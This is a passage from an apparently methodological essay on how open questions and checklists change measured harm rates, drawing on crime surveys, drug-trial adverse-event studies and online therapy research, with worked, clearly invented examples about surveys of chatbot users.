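| Simple assault | 16.5 | 28.9 | 1.75 |
| Rape | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.57 |
| All violent crime | 32.1 | 47.8 | 1.49 |

The pattern fits the four-stage account well. The estimate for robbery hardly changed (the small difference could easily be chance), and few people forget a robbery or wonder whether it was a crime. The estimate for simple assault, which involves no weapon and at most a minor injury, rose by 75%, and the estimate for rape rose by 157%. Estimates also rose more for violence by people the victim knew than for violence by strangers. If people were just suggestible or in the habit of saying yes, the robbery estimate would probably have risen too. However, more of the new interviews also took place by telephone with a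 computer guiding the interviewer, and earlier tests had suggested that this increases reporting, so the change in format may not explain the whole increase.

The way people answer the items on a list can also affect how much they report. Survey designers can let people pick out whatever applies, or require a yes or no for each item. The Pew Research Center (2019) notes that the two layouts sometimes give very different estimates, and that earlier studies had left it unclear which is more accurate. Interviewers on the same crime survey used to read out a string of examples and take one answer for the whole string. In *National Crime Victimization Survey Redesign*, Edwards, Cantor and colleagues (2023) later tested a new version in which people answered yes or no to each example. Although the new version had fewer examples (29 instead of 37), people gave about 50% more positive answers, counting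 one for each block of questions in which they reported a crime. The average was 0.20 per person in the old version, and 0.30 and 0.32 in two variants of the new one.

The new version drew more reports with fewer examples, which suggests that it matters whether people stop to consider each item, as well as how many items there are. Another possible reason, according to Edwards and colleagues, is that the new version began with questions about policing and neighbourhood safety, which may have put people in mind of crime. It also had a set of questions about vandalism, which the old version lacked, and this alone would have produced some extra positive answers. But *Update on the NCVS Instrument Redesign* (Truman and Brotsos, 2022) reports that the rate of violent crime rose too, so vandalism can't be the whole explanation. In January 2024 the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the survey,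 began giving the old and new versions to separate parts of its full sample, which should provide a much larger comparison.

The crime survey also gives some indication of whether the extra reports are true. Martin warns that examples prompt people to report ineligible incidents as well as eligible ones, and influence which incidents they mention. In one experiment, two sets of questions produced the same overall rate, but the set with more reminders of street crime brought out many more crimes by strangers than the set with more reminders of events around the home.

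However, the crime survey checks each yes before counting it, unlike a symptom checklist whose answers go straight into a harm rate. The interviewer asks what happened, and the survey counts the incident only if the details fit the definition of a crime. If the additional reports in the later test had been mostly confusion or agreeableness, a smaller share of incidents should have passed this check. But Edwards and colleagues found that incidents from the new version were at least as likely to be correctly classified as crimes as those from the old one. This is evidence that the extra reports were not mostly noise, although the check relies on the same person's account and so can't catch a convincing false memory.

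## Which harms does each method miss?

Several of the researchers whose studies Allen and colleagues reviewed expected an open question to bring out the harms that matter and a checklist to add mostly minor ones. There is good evidence that the events people mention in answer to an open question are worse on average, but in some studies open questions clearly didn't catch most of the bad events.

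### The case for open questions

Ten studies in the review asked the same people an open question and a checklist, and looked at the kinds of events they reported. In six, the events from the open question tended to be more severe or more bothersome. Three found no difference in severity. In the tenth, the reviewers' own antimalarial study, every event that the checklist added was mild, but the review doesn't give the severity of the events from the open question, so the two can't be compared.

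Results from some of the six studies strongly favour open questions. In Reilly and Zbrozek's telephone study of people with high blood pressure, people reported far more symptoms with the checklist than with open questions, but only 18% of the symptoms that bothered them "a lot" or "extremely" were first reported in response to the checklist. Barber and colleagues (1995) studied 92 people in a trial of an eye treatment. Those who reported side effects in answer to the open question were less satisfied with their medicine, and less likely to take it as prescribed, than those who did not.

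Brent and colleagues' trial, which compared separate groups of depressed adolescents, supports the same conclusion. Weekly use of a rating scale brought out many more self-harm events than spontaneous reports did, but the rates of serious events were about the same (8.4% and 7.3%). The scale also revealed events sooner, at a median of two weeks into treatment, compared with five weeks without it.

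Rabkin and colleagues compared general questions with a long checklist in trials of psychiatric drugs (*General versus systematic inquiry about emergent clinical events with SAFTEE*, 1992). The events patients reported in response to general questions were more distressing and interfered more often with daily life. Doctors suspended or stopped the drug over some of them, whereas events from the list led to closer monitoring or a different dose. No medically serious event came from the list alone. (Allen and colleagues' table reverses this.) The researchers advised against using the list routinely in all trials because it took so long.

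### A higher share of a smaller number

Rabkin and colleagues' data also include some of the best evidence against the claim. The checklist accounted for 61% of the events that the investigators rated severe or very severe, and for 65% of those they judged to have severely disrupted patients' lives.

Both sets of findings can be true because the list produced about five times as many events as the general questions. If the other 39% of severe events came from the general questions, events reported that way were roughly three times as likely to be severe as those from the list. The list still produced more severe events in total. The absence of serious events is also consistent with the 61%, because a severe symptom does not always put someone in hospital.

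Greenhill and colleagues interviewed the families of 59 children, starting with general questions, then asking about known drug effects, and ending with a body review. Their results allow a fuller calculation. *Comparison of increasingly detailed elicitation methods for the assessment of adverse events* (2004) gives the number of new events at each stage, and PsychiatryOnline's *Well-Chosen Questions Elicit More Side-Effect Information* (2005) gives the number that led to medical action, such as a change of dose, a laboratory test or closer monitoring.

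| Stage of the interview | New events | Led to action | Share of this stage's events that led to action | Share of all 36 events that led to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 48 | 15 | 31% | 42% |
| Known drug effects | 16 | 2 | 12% | 6% |
| Body review | 129 | 19 | 15% | 53% |

A clinic using the general questions alone would have missed 21 of the 36 events that led to action, as the last column shows. The fourth column, read alone, makes the general questions look twice as good as either list. The share of such events they found may be even lower than 42%, because the 36 include only events that came up at some point in the interview.

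The general questions missed most of the moderate and severe events. Allen and colleagues report that 54% of the events from the general questions were moderate or severe, compared with 75% from the questions about known drug effects and 37% from the body review. These percentages correspond to about 26, 12 and 48 events. The body review therefore brought out more moderate and severe events than the other two stages combined, along with about 80 mild ones.

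The order of the stages also affects the comparison. The general questions came first, so every event a family was ready to mention counted toward them, and the lists could add only what was left. If the interview had begun with the body review, many of those events would probably have counted toward the review instead.

Open questions take less time. The general questions took 4.3 minutes on average, and the body review took 15.5. Across the 59 families, this was about 17 minutes of general questions or about 48 minutes of body review for each event that led to action.

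### Severe events that people left out

Some people do not mention severe harms in answer to an open question. In Sheftell and colleagues' study of 415 people taking migraine drugs, 31 (7.5%) did not mention an event when asked openly but then rated it as severe on the checklist. By comparison, only 118 people reported any event in response to the open question. Downing and colleagues (1970) scored the intensity of psychiatric patients' side effects. High scores were more common among patients who reported a side effect both when asked openly and on the checklist (90%) than among those who reported one only on the checklist (50%). However, 12 of the 38 high scorers had reported nothing when asked openly.

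*A new questionnaire for assessment of adverse events associated with triptans* (Feleppa, Sheftell and colleagues, 2004) reported preliminary results from 108 people in Italy. People rated a similar share of events severe with the open question (23.6%) and the 49-item list (20.0%), so the list did not add only milder complaints. With the list, reports of chest pain rose from 1.9% of people to 8.6%, and palpitations from 6.7% to 17.3%. Triptans narrow blood vessels, so a doctor would want to know about both. Reports of weakness didn't rise. Only two people rated an event severe on the list after leaving it out of their open answers, a much smaller share than in the larger study.

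Mild events aren't necessarily trivial either. In the antimalarial trials, staff judged that the drug was unlikely to have caused any of the additional events. But *How experiences become data* points out that such judgements about single cases are unreliable, and that a pooled analysis might show that events staff dismissed one by one were drug reactions. If 3% of people on a placebo and 6% of people on a drug have mild dizziness, no doctor could tell from one patient that the drug was responsible. Comparing the two groups could reveal the difference, but only if the trial recorded the dizziness.

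People also disagree about which harms are trivial. Allen and colleagues give the example of persistent nausea in cancer patients, which doctors may consider minor and patients debilitating. In Greenhill and colleagues' study, 66% of parents called the body review very useful, but only 28% of clinicians did. Payment may explain some of the gap, since three of the five sites paid parents for their time, and the paid parents were more satisfied. Still, clinicians decide whether to take medical action, so judging an event's importance by whether it led to action reflects their view, and a parent might have judged differently.

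### What checklists miss

Monteiro and colleagues (1987) tested clomipramine, an antidepressant, in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Before treatment, 33 of the patients could reach orgasm normally. In interviews that asked directly about sexual function, nearly all of the 24 who took the drug, and none of the nine who took a placebo, said they now had difficulty reaching orgasm or could not reach it at all. Yet 36% of those affected had not reported the problem on an earlier checklist, even though it troubled them and some were secretly taking less of the drug because of it.

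Embarrassment probably explains part of this, but the wording may have contributed too. Segraves (1998), in *Antidepressant-Induced Sexual Dysfunction*, notes that a questionnaire in the trial asked about sexual satisfaction, and that the answers did not distinguish patients on the drug from those on the placebo. A man who can no longer reach orgasm may still call his sex life satisfactory, and one whose sex life was already poor may see no change to report. A checklist can therefore miss a harm it appears to cover, because the item asks about something slightly different.

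The open approach did no better overall, since only about a third of the affected patients raised the problem themselves, but it found some patients the checklist missed. Allen and colleagues count ten patients on clomipramine who did not report the problem on the checklist, three of whom had mentioned it without being asked about it specifically.

Other studies of antidepressants suggest that unprompted reports miss many sexual problems. *Switching to Vortioxetine in Patients with Poorly Tolerated Antidepressant-Related Sexual Dysfunction* puts the rate from spontaneous reports at 15–20% and the real rate at over 60–80%. These ranges do not come from one group of patients questioned in two ways, so differences between drugs and patients may explain some of the gap.

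Rabkin and colleagues identified 23 events that patients reported more than five times as often on the list as in answer to the general questions. Sexual problems were not among them, which suggests that open questions don't always miss embarrassing harms. The general questions seemed to do worse with problems of mood and thinking. The researchers suspected that their introduction had led patients to think the questions weren't about such things. A survey introduced as being about a piece of software could easily give the same impression.

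A checklist also can't record a harm that nobody thought to put on it. This matters most when an exposure is new, because whoever writes the list can include only harms they already know about or can imagine.

Checklists may even discourage people from reporting harms that aren't listed. Huskisson and colleagues (1974) compared two painkillers in 60 rheumatology patients, using an open question at some hospitals and a checklist at others. Patients given the checklist reported listed events more often, and unlisted events less often, than patients given the open question. The patients and staff differed between hospitals, so this is weak evidence on its own. But it agrees with Schuman and Presser's experiment, which asked people to name the country's most important problem. Almost nobody mentioned the energy shortage when given a list that left it out.

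A longer list helps only up to a point. De Vries and colleagues' checklist for people with diabetes had 252 items. Most people finished it in under an hour, but that is still a lot to ask of a volunteer. *How experiences become data* concludes that no practical checklist could cover everything that people forget or dismiss. The patient form described in *generic patient self report and investigator report instruments* (2005) therefore combines a checklist with space for new or unusual events. People can then report a harm that isn't listed, but if lists teach them what counts as a harm, many will leave the space blank.

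### The missing gold standard

To count the harms a method misses, researchers need a gold standard, a measure they trust enough to check the others against. Allen and colleagues found that none of the 33 studies had a true one. Some of the studies' researchers worried that checklists lead people to report things that never happened. Allen and colleagues found no evidence of this, but the studies could hardly have shown whether the extra reports from checklists were true, because nobody knew what had happened to the participants.

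Two methods can agree and both be wrong. If a woman is too embarrassed either to mention a problem aloud or to tick it on a checklist, both methods will miss it. Ratings of severity are also uncertain. When Jacobson and colleagues had different staff assess the same patients, the staff generally agreed well on whether there had been any events, but poorly on individual events and how severe they were. Many of the comparisons above depend on similar ratings by staff or patients.

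Clomipramine is a rare case with good outside evidence. The problem affected nearly everyone on the drug and no one on the placebo, and Segraves cites two separate studies in which doctors used the drug's delaying effect to treat premature ejaculation. The interviews therefore almost certainly found a real harm that the blank checklists missed. Few harms are this specific or affect such a large share of people. Headaches and bad sleep are common without any drug, so a small increase in either would be far harder to confirm.

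Decoys offer a partial check on checklist answers. Feleppa and colleagues listed some symptoms that they did not expect triptans to cause, and a high rate of ticks for these would suggest that people were reporting things unrelated to the drug. However, the published results don't separate the decoys from the other symptoms, and even if they did, a ticked decoy could be a real symptom with another cause. Medical records can confirm some events that led to treatment, and conversation logs could be a second measure of some chatbot harms, but neither would show whether someone had an unpleasant week and told nobody.

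Without such checks, a higher count is not evidence that a method is more accurate. In the invented example of 100 chatbot users, the true rate was 20%. The checklist's 26% was closer to that than the open question's 8%, but a checklist twice as long might have given 40%, which is further off than 8%. A researcher who had only the three measured rates couldn't have told which was the most accurate.

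## Does the choice of question change comparisons between groups?

People usually want to compare one harm rate with another, such as a drug's with a placebo's, one chatbot's with its rival's, or this year's with last year's. Sometimes the question format barely affects the comparison, because a checklist raises the rate in both groups by about the same amount. In Barrowman's 1970 study, one of those that Allen and colleagues reviewed, 24 healthy volunteers received either pentagastrin, a drug that makes the stomach produce acid, or a placebo. When asked to describe any unusual sensation, people on the drug mentioned 2.1 on average and people on the placebo mentioned none. On a checklist, the averages were 3.2 and 1. The checklist added about one event per person in both groups, so the difference between them barely changed.

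The ratio did change, because the drug appeared to roughly triple complaints on the checklist but to cause all of them on the open question. When researchers measure the share of people harmed instead of counting events, the format can also change the gap between groups, and therefore how many people they need to detect it.

### How errors shrink a difference

Anyone who measures a harm rate counts the people who had a harm and reported it, plus the people who had none but reported one anyway. With sensitivity as the share of harmed people detected, and specificity as the share of unharmed people left uncounted, that gives:

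observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

The first term, 1 − specificity, is the rate the question would produce if nobody had any harm at all. If the question is equally accurate in both groups, this term is the same for both and disappears when we subtract one observed rate from the other:

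difference in observed rates = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × difference in true rates

The multiplier is 1 for a perfect question and smaller for any other, so error rates that are the same in both groups can shrink the measured difference but never enlarge it. The groups stay in the same order as long as the multiplier is above zero, which means that harmed people are more likely to report a harm than unharmed people are. If harmed and unharmed people are equally likely to report one, the two groups will have the same measured rate whatever their true rates.

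If a question produces no false reports (a specificity of 100%), the observed ratio between two groups' rates is correct even if the question misses most harms, because it misses the same proportion in each group. False reports pull the ratio towards 1, since they add a similar amount to both rates.

### An invented comparison of two chatbots

Suppose that in one month 10% of chatbot A's users and 5% of chatbot B's users experience a harm. Researchers could ask an open question with a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 99%, or use a checklist with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%.

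| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Difference, in points | Ratio | Users needed per chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect question | 10% | 5% | 5 | 2.0 | 430 |
| Open question | 3.9% | 2.45% | 1.45 | 1.6 | 2,300 |
| Checklist | 36% | 33% | 3 | 1.1 | 3,900 |

The last column gives the approximate number of users needed for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference (80% power). It uses the conventional 5% significance level, at which two identical chatbots would appear to differ one time in 20. If *a* and *b* are the observed rates, the number is 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)².

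The checklist preserves twice as much of the true difference as the open question but needs about 70% more users to detect it, because percentages vary much more by chance near 50% than near zero. The bracket in the formula, which measures this variation, is about seven times as large for the checklist, while the squared difference is only about four times as large.

These results depend heavily on the checklist's specificity. The next table varies it and keeps the sensitivity at 90%.

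| Specificity of the checklist | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Difference, in points | Users needed per chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 42.5% | 2.5 | 6,200 |
| 70% | 36% | 33% | 3 | 3,900 |
| 80% | 27% | 23.5% | 3.5 | 2,400 |
| 90% | 18% | 14% | 4 | 1,300 |
| 99% | 9.9% | 5.45% | 4.45 | 560 |

The checklist needs fewer users than the open question once its specificity exceeds about 81%. Below that point, the open question's advantage depends on its own specificity staying close to 99%. If it were 95%, the open question would need about 6,400 users per chatbot. The checklist also does better when harms are common, because fewer unharmed people can then falsely report one. If the true rates were 40% and 20%, the original checklist would need about 270 users per chatbot and the original open question about 400.

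Each item on a long checklist can be above the 81% line while the checklist as a whole is below it, since 53 items with a specificity of 99% each can have a combined specificity of only 59%. In that case, researchers who compare the share of users with any harm would do better with the open question, while those who compare one particular symptom might do better with the checklist. If they compare all 53 symptoms at the 5% level, they will find two or three significant differences by chance.

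### Correcting the observed rate

If researchers know the sensitivity and specificity, they can run the formula backwards, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For chatbot A's 36% on the original checklist, this gives 0.06 ÷ 0.6, or 10%, which is correct. But researchers seldom know either figure for a question about symptoms, and a small mistake can make the estimate badly wrong. If they assumed a specificity of 75% when it was 70%, they would estimate true rates of 17% and 12% for the two chatbots. If they assumed 65%, they would get 2% for chatbot A and an impossible −4% for chatbot B.

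The corrected difference stays much closer to the true value of 5 points, at 4.6 in the first case and 5.5 in the second. So a researcher who knows a checklist's accuracy only roughly may be able to estimate how much two groups differ, even if they can't estimate how often either comes to harm. But the correction doesn't make the difference easier to detect, because it increases the difference and its margin of error by the same factor.

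### What drug trials found

The main evidence on whether the question format changes which group appears worse off comes from five drug studies in Allen and colleagues' review, and their results conflict.

In two of them, only a checklist showed a difference between the groups. *Comparison of labetalol and propranolol in hypertension* (Nicholls, Husaini and colleagues, 1980) tested two blood pressure drugs in a double-blind trial of 24 people. According to the review, with a checklist, people reported an average of 5.4 events on labetalol and 3.6 on propranolol, a significant difference. In their spontaneous reports, the averages were 1.6 and 1.5. Five people could not tolerate labetalol and two could not tolerate propranolol, which agrees with the checklist, although a difference that small could easily be chance.

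Downing and colleagues compared drugs with a placebo in 123 psychiatric patients. They began by asking "How are you feeling?", and if a patient mentioned nothing relevant to the drug, they ended by asking how the drug made the patient feel. In answer to these questions, 45 patients reported an event, and 65 reported one on a 28-item checklist. Significantly more patients reported an event on the drugs than on the placebo when they used the checklist, but not when they answered the open questions.

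*At equipotent doses, isradipine is better tolerated than amlodipine* (Hermans et al., 1994) reports the opposite. When staff asked patients an open question about how they had felt, 33.3% of those on amlodipine reported an adverse event, compared with 18.4% of those on isradipine. A six-item checklist of known effects of this class of drug showed no significant difference in the share of people reporting any effect. The open question detected a real difference, since eight people stopped taking amlodipine because of swollen ankles and nobody stopped isradipine for that reason.

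The checklist did not show that the two drugs were equal. With about a hundred people on each drug and an overall checklist rate of 31%, even a gap of 12 points would not have been statistically significant. The checklist did reveal a difference in severity, with people on amlodipine rating their swollen ankles and nausea as worse.

The largest trial is also the hardest to classify. *Analysis of adverse effects among patients with essential hypertension* (Rosenthal, Bahrmann and colleagues, 1996) compared quinapril in 5,053 people with metoprolol in 506. In the text of their review, Allen and colleagues list this trial among those that found a difference only with a checklist. But their table shows a statistically significant difference only with the open question, of about 3 percentage points (P = 0.027), compared with about 4 points on the checklist (P = 0.078).

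The table is more likely to be right, because its P values are roughly what groups of this size would produce with overall rates of 13% and 50%. If so, the checklist showed the slightly larger difference but still missed statistical significance because, as in the invented example, chance variation is greater around 50%. The contrast between 3 points and 4 means little. Rosenthal and colleagues concluded that people tolerated the two drugs about equally well, and found no difference by either method in reactions typical of quinapril's class of drug, such as a cough.

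Wernicke and colleagues (2005) compared the methods one symptom at a time, using data on 635 people. For each of 29 events, they divided the rate on the drug by the rate on the placebo. This ratio was larger for 22 of the events when people reported them in their own words than when they used the checklist, though few of these differences between the methods were significant. However, the percentage-point difference between drug and placebo was more often larger on the checklist, which also produced more significant differences between drug and placebo (nine events, against five).

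The formula predicts this apparent contradiction when a checklist detects more real harms but also collects more false reports. In the invented comparison, the open question also gave the larger ratio (1.6 against 1.1) and the checklist the larger difference (3 points against 1.45). Wernicke and colleagues' count of significant results favours the checklist, which makes sense if false ticks are rare on any single item.

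The difference between groups in the share of people reporting any event can be smaller with a checklist than with an open question. In Borghi and colleagues' trial, that share was 11 percentage points higher on chlorthalidone than on oxprenolol when people were given a blank card, but only 4 points higher when they were given a checklist.

Allen and colleagues drew no conclusion about which method is better at detecting differences between groups, and these trials don't justify one. Sorting the trials by which method reached significance exaggerates how much they conflict, because P values just below and just above 0.05 are nearly the same evidence. The trials also compared different outcomes: Nicholls and colleagues averaged the number of events, Hermans and colleagues counted people, and Wernicke and colleagues compared individual symptoms. None of the five trials clearly shows one drug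 looking worse under one method and better under the other.

### When one group is readier to report

The discussion so far has assumed that the question is equally accurate in both groups. This is plausible in double-blind trials, because drugs are assigned at random and nobody knows who is taking which one. Comparisons of women with men, or of daily chatbot users with occasional ones, have neither safeguard.

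If chatbot B's users in the earlier example are slightly readier to tick boxes on the original checklist, so that its specificity among them is 67% instead of 70%, both chatbots have an observed rate of about 36%. If the specificity among B's users is 60%, B's observed rate is 42.5%, which is higher than A's even though B harms half as many people. A larger survey would not correct this error and would make researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

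The open question is vulnerable in another way, because its sensitivity is so low that one group could volunteer a much larger share of its harms than the other. If B's users mentioned 59% of their harms and A's users 30%, the observed rates would be equal. On the checklist, raising the sensitivity among B's users from 90% to 100% would raise their rate by only half a point. Checklists therefore protect a comparison fairly well against differences in forgetting and reticence, but poorly against differences in how readily people tick items.

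Ciccolunghi and Chaudri's experiment with company employees suggests that such differences can be large. According to the review's table, the checklist raised the share of people reporting a symptom, relative to the form with three blank lines, by 26 points among employees who were taking medicines and by 66 points among those who were not. The gap between the two groups therefore shifted by 40 points with the form. The review's text says that the checklist made a significant difference only for those taking medicines, but the table contradicts this. The employees taking medicines may have had more symptoms to report, or may have already been thinking about their health. On the checklist, 89% of all employees reported a symptom, which left little room for the groups to differ.

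Other group differences can be misread when they are reported as counts, not rates. Landén and colleagues (2005) asked 119 psychiatric patients whether they had felt different in any way since starting a new treatment, and two women and five men mentioned a sexual problem. On a rating scale for three specific problems, 29 women and 20 men reported one. The order of the sexes reverses in these counts but may not reverse in the rates. The first comparison was significant (P = 0.01), which is possible only if women far outnumbered men. A split of about 83 women and 36 men would roughly reproduce the results of both significance tests. Men would then have had the higher rate both times, at about 14% against 2% on the open question and 56% against 35% on the scale.

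Os and colleagues (1994) studied coughs in an 828-person trial of two blood pressure drugs. On lisinopril, women were about three times as likely as men to report a cough, whether spontaneously or on a checklist. Smoking made no difference to spontaneous reports, but on the checklist 16% of non-smokers and 7% of smokers reported a cough. The spontaneous reports may have been too few to reveal a real difference, or smokers and non-smokers may have differed in what they thought worth ticking.

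The crudest mistake in comparing AI systems would be to use rates from different question formats. If the company behind chatbot A published its 3.9% from an open question and the company behind chatbot B published its 33% from a checklist, chatbot B would appear more than eight times as harmful, even though it is the safer one. Asking both sets of users the same questions would remove that mistake, but the users could still differ because people choose their chatbots. Researchers who randomly assign people to one chatbot or the other have better reason to assume that the errors in the two groups' answers match.

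When the aim is to count adverse reactions, a checklist can also distort comparisons between groups of users. If it asks about sleep, every bad night with another cause is a false positive, so its specificity depends on how well each group would sleep without chatbots. People with depression often sleep badly, so they would have a higher measured harm rate than other users even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's sleep.

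Comparisons over time can go wrong even when the wording stays the same. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's users experience a harm in both years, but news stories about AI and mental health make people more willing to tick items, and the checklist's specificity falls from 70% to 65%. The observed rate rises from 36% to 40.5%. This 4.5-point rise is larger than the 3-point rise the checklist would have shown if its specificity had stayed at 70% and the true rate had doubled from 5% to 10%. Splitting the sample between old and new questions, as the US crime survey did, would not reveal the effect of the news stories, because people in both halves would have read them.

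## Does the effect appear in psychological and digital treatments?

Online psychological treatments have more in common with chatbots than medicines do. The product is software, people mostly use it alone at home, and the harms they report are mostly psychological, such as anxiety, shame or loneliness. In the studies below, as in drug trials, fewer users reported a negative effect in answer to an open question (8% to 18%) than on a list (22% to 79%). None of the researchers who studied online treatments randomised the format of the question, so their figures are much weaker evidence than Bent and colleagues' experiment.

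In the largest open-question study, Alexander Rozental and colleagues (2015) analysed what 558 patients in four trials of online treatment had written about negative effects. Of these patients, 9.3% reported a negative effect, according to Lukka, Vesterinen and colleagues (2025) in *Patients prefer easy adverse event reporting*. In *Affect-Focused Psychodynamic Internet-Based Therapy for Adolescent Depression*, Lindqvist, Mechler and colleagues (2020) asked 34 adolescents one open question about negative effects at the end of an online therapy, and six (18%) described a negative effect. Two found the format stressful, two felt distress when they faced thoughts and feelings they had been avoiding, and one felt lonely communicating by text. The sixth became painfully aware of being angry, but also said that learning to master the anger was a long-term gain.

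Drug trials seldom get answers like that one. Dizziness from a blood pressure tablet is clearly a side effect, but a therapist may want an anxious patient to face something frightening, and the patient will probably feel worse for a while. Patients asked about "negative effects" must each decide whether feeling worse counts as a harm.

### The Negative Effects Questionnaire

Several studies that used a list chose the Negative Effects Questionnaire (NEQ). Rozental, Kottorp and colleagues describe its development in *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments* (2016). They wrote 60 items based on earlier research, an expert consensus statement and patients' open answers, including those from the four trials. They then gave the list to 653 people who were having or had recently had therapy, and used the pattern of answers to choose 32 items. Ten items concern symptoms, eleven concern the quality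 of the treatment, and the rest cover hopelessness, feelings of failure, dependency on the treatment or therapist, and stigma.

For each item, the patient marks whether something happened (for example, "I had more problems with my sleep"), rates how badly it affected them, and chooses whether the treatment or other circumstances probably caused it. Researchers can therefore use the same answers to calculate a rate of all events or a rate of reactions (events the patient attributes to the treatment), at any threshold of severity. An open question at the end lets patients report anything the list left out.

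Drawing on patients' open answers is a good way to find harms that researchers wouldn't have thought of, but the statistical analysis then removed some items that might have mattered. Four of the original items concerned online treatment, such as being dissatisfied with the user interface. Rozental and colleagues dropped them because people's answers to these items were only weakly related to their other answers. That is a sensible reason to drop an item from a scale whose scores are meant to add up, but not from a list of harms, since a harm can be common without accompanying any other. The NEQ therefore has no items about the software, although researchers now use it to study online treatments.

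In the sample of 653, more than a third reported unpleasant memories (38.4%), more stress (37.7%) or more anxiety (37.2%). These figures cannot be generalised to all therapy patients, because 464 of the participants found the survey through a newspaper article or radio programme about the negative effects of therapy. The items on quality also stretch the idea of a negative effect, since they include not always understanding the treatment, which 31.7% reported.

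### Why the rates can't be compared directly

Two later studies used the NEQ. In *Efficacy of internet-delivered acceptance and commitment therapy for severe health anxiety*, Hoffmann, Rask and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned Danish patients to an online therapy or an online discussion forum. In *Introducing and Evaluating the Effectiveness of Online Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, Molander, Berman and colleagues (2024) studied an online treatment for gambling at a Swedish clinic.

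Other researchers have used different lists. In *Treatment Without Cost?*, Baumeister, Schuurmans and colleagues (2025) tested a German self-help programme for depression using the PANEPS-I, which groups negative effects into side effects, malpractice and unethical procedure. Students in the trial reported in *Efficacy of a self-guided online resilience intervention for improving mental health* answered two lists, one of which also covered positive effects.

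| Treatment | Question | People who answered | Reported at least one negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online treatments, four trials | Open question | 558 | 9% |
| Online therapy for depressed adolescents | Open question | 34 | 18% |
| Self-help programme for depression | PANEPS-I, side effects | about 100 | 22% |
| Self-help programme for depression | PANEPS-I, unethical procedure | about 100 | 29% |
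| Self-help programme for depression | PANEPS-I, malpractice | about 100 | 68% |
| Resilience programme for students | List of positive and negative effects | 79 | 54% |
| Resilience programme for students | List of negative effects only | 79 | 67% |
| Online gambling treatment | NEQ | 30 | 67% |
| Online therapy for health anxiety | NEQ | 52 | 79% |
| Discussion forum for health anxiety | NEQ | 41 | 46% |

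Lukka and colleagues also cite a rate of 22.7%, measured with another standard list, for a self-help app for people with depressive symptoms. Every list in these studies produced a higher rate than either open question. But the studies differ in the treatment, the patients, who stayed long enough to answer, and what counted as a negative effect. Some of these differences could account for a large gap even if the question format had no effect.

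In the gambling study, the measured rate of negative effects depends heavily on who answers. The clinic gave patients the NEQ with the last module of the treatment, and only 30 of 218 completed it. Twenty of them reported a negative effect. The rate among all 218 would be 9% if none of the other 188 patients had one, and 95% if all of them did. Patients who quit because the treatment upset them would never have reached the questionnaire.

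The studies also treat attribution differently. Hoffmann and colleagues counted only the effects that patients blamed on the treatment. The 20 gambling patients include some who attributed negative effects to other causes. On average, patients blamed the treatment for 72% of the effects they reported, and neither of the two who reported suicidal thoughts blamed the treatment for them. On the list that covered both kinds of effect, 43 of the 79 students reported a negative one, most often more loneliness, but only two or three blamed the programme.

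The highest PANEPS-I rate depends on a broad definition of harm. The most common complaints under "malpractice" were that the programme took too much time or put too much pressure on the user (49%) and that it did not deal enough with personal problems (42%). Yet only two of 86 users felt that they had changed for the worse because of the programme. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that such complaints may reflect a mismatch between the programme and what users expected or needed, and they note that the list doesn't measure how much an effect hurt anyone. They also cite a study by Fenski and colleagues in which 8% of users of an online depression treatment described negative effects in their own words. The question format does not explain the whole gap between 8% and 68%, because few people would describe a time-consuming programme as a harm unless they saw it on a list.

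Checklists probably raise the measured rate of harm in psychological and digital treatments for the same reasons as in drug trials, but these studies can't show by how much.

### Negative effects of a discussion forum

The forum in Hoffmann and colleagues' trial is the most informative row of the table, because very few studies of online treatment give a comparison group the same list of negative effects. The researchers randomly assigned 101 people with severe health anxiety to 12 weeks of therapy or the forum. The therapy consisted of seven modules with written guidance from a psychologist or a trainee. In the forum, patients could discuss seven topics anonymously, and clinicians only monitored their posts. More than a third of the forum group never posted, yet 46% of the forum patients who answered the NEQ blamed the forum for at least one negative effect.

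Many of these reports are probably background. People with severe health anxiety have bad weeks whatever they are doing, and some will blame whatever they are using at the time. If so, asking patients about the cause did not remove the background reports, although it seems to have removed nearly all of them in the student trial.

Still, the 46% isn't a clean estimate of the background rate. Reading about other people's fears of illness could make someone more anxious. Many of the NEQ's quality items, such as unfulfilled expectations, are also fair complaints about a forum. Patients knew which treatment they had received, and those in the forum knew they could have the therapy later, which may have lowered their opinion of the forum.

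If, however, the forum harmed nobody and the NEQ was equally accurate in both groups, the 46% would be the share of unharmed people who report a harm anyway. Since 79% of the therapy group reported one, the formula for observed rates gives a true rate of at least 61% in that group. The simple difference between the groups, 33 percentage points, would be too low because some of the people harmed by the therapy would have reported a harm even without it. The comparison group makes this estimate possible, but the assumptions are too doubtful for the 61% to be reliable.

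A different measure of harm reverses the order of the groups. On a scale of health anxiety, five of 43 forum patients (12%) had got worse six months after treatment, and none of the therapy patients had. The therapy group also improved by an average of 19 points more on a 0-to-100 scale. Someone who chose the treatment with the smaller share of patients reporting a negative effect would choose the forum, which helped people much less.

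In the therapy group, 36% of patients reported more anxiety. Hoffmann and colleagues think patients often feel more anxious while changing unhelpful habits. In both groups, reporting negative effects had no detectable connection with getting worse on the scale. Two earlier trials of online therapy for health anxiety used a single open question, and more anxiety was the main negative effect in those too. The open question and the list therefore identified the same most common kind of harm, even if they would have produced different rates.

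### Prompts and effort

Lukka and colleagues' own study shows that the rate of reported adverse events can vary greatly even without a checklist. The study was part of a Finnish trial of *Meliora*, a game designed to treat depression. In the trial, 1,001 adults were asked to play for at least 24 hours over 12 weeks. Patients could report adverse events in four ways, always in their own words. Each time they finished one of the game's 28 levels, a box appeared where they could give feedback, describe their experience and report adverse events. They could also open a support form from the main menu, email the trial staff or phone them.

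Of the patients, 11.3% reported an adverse event through the box, 4.1% by email, 1.1% through the menu form and 0.4% by phone. Altogether, 148 people (14.8%) reported an event, and most used only one method.

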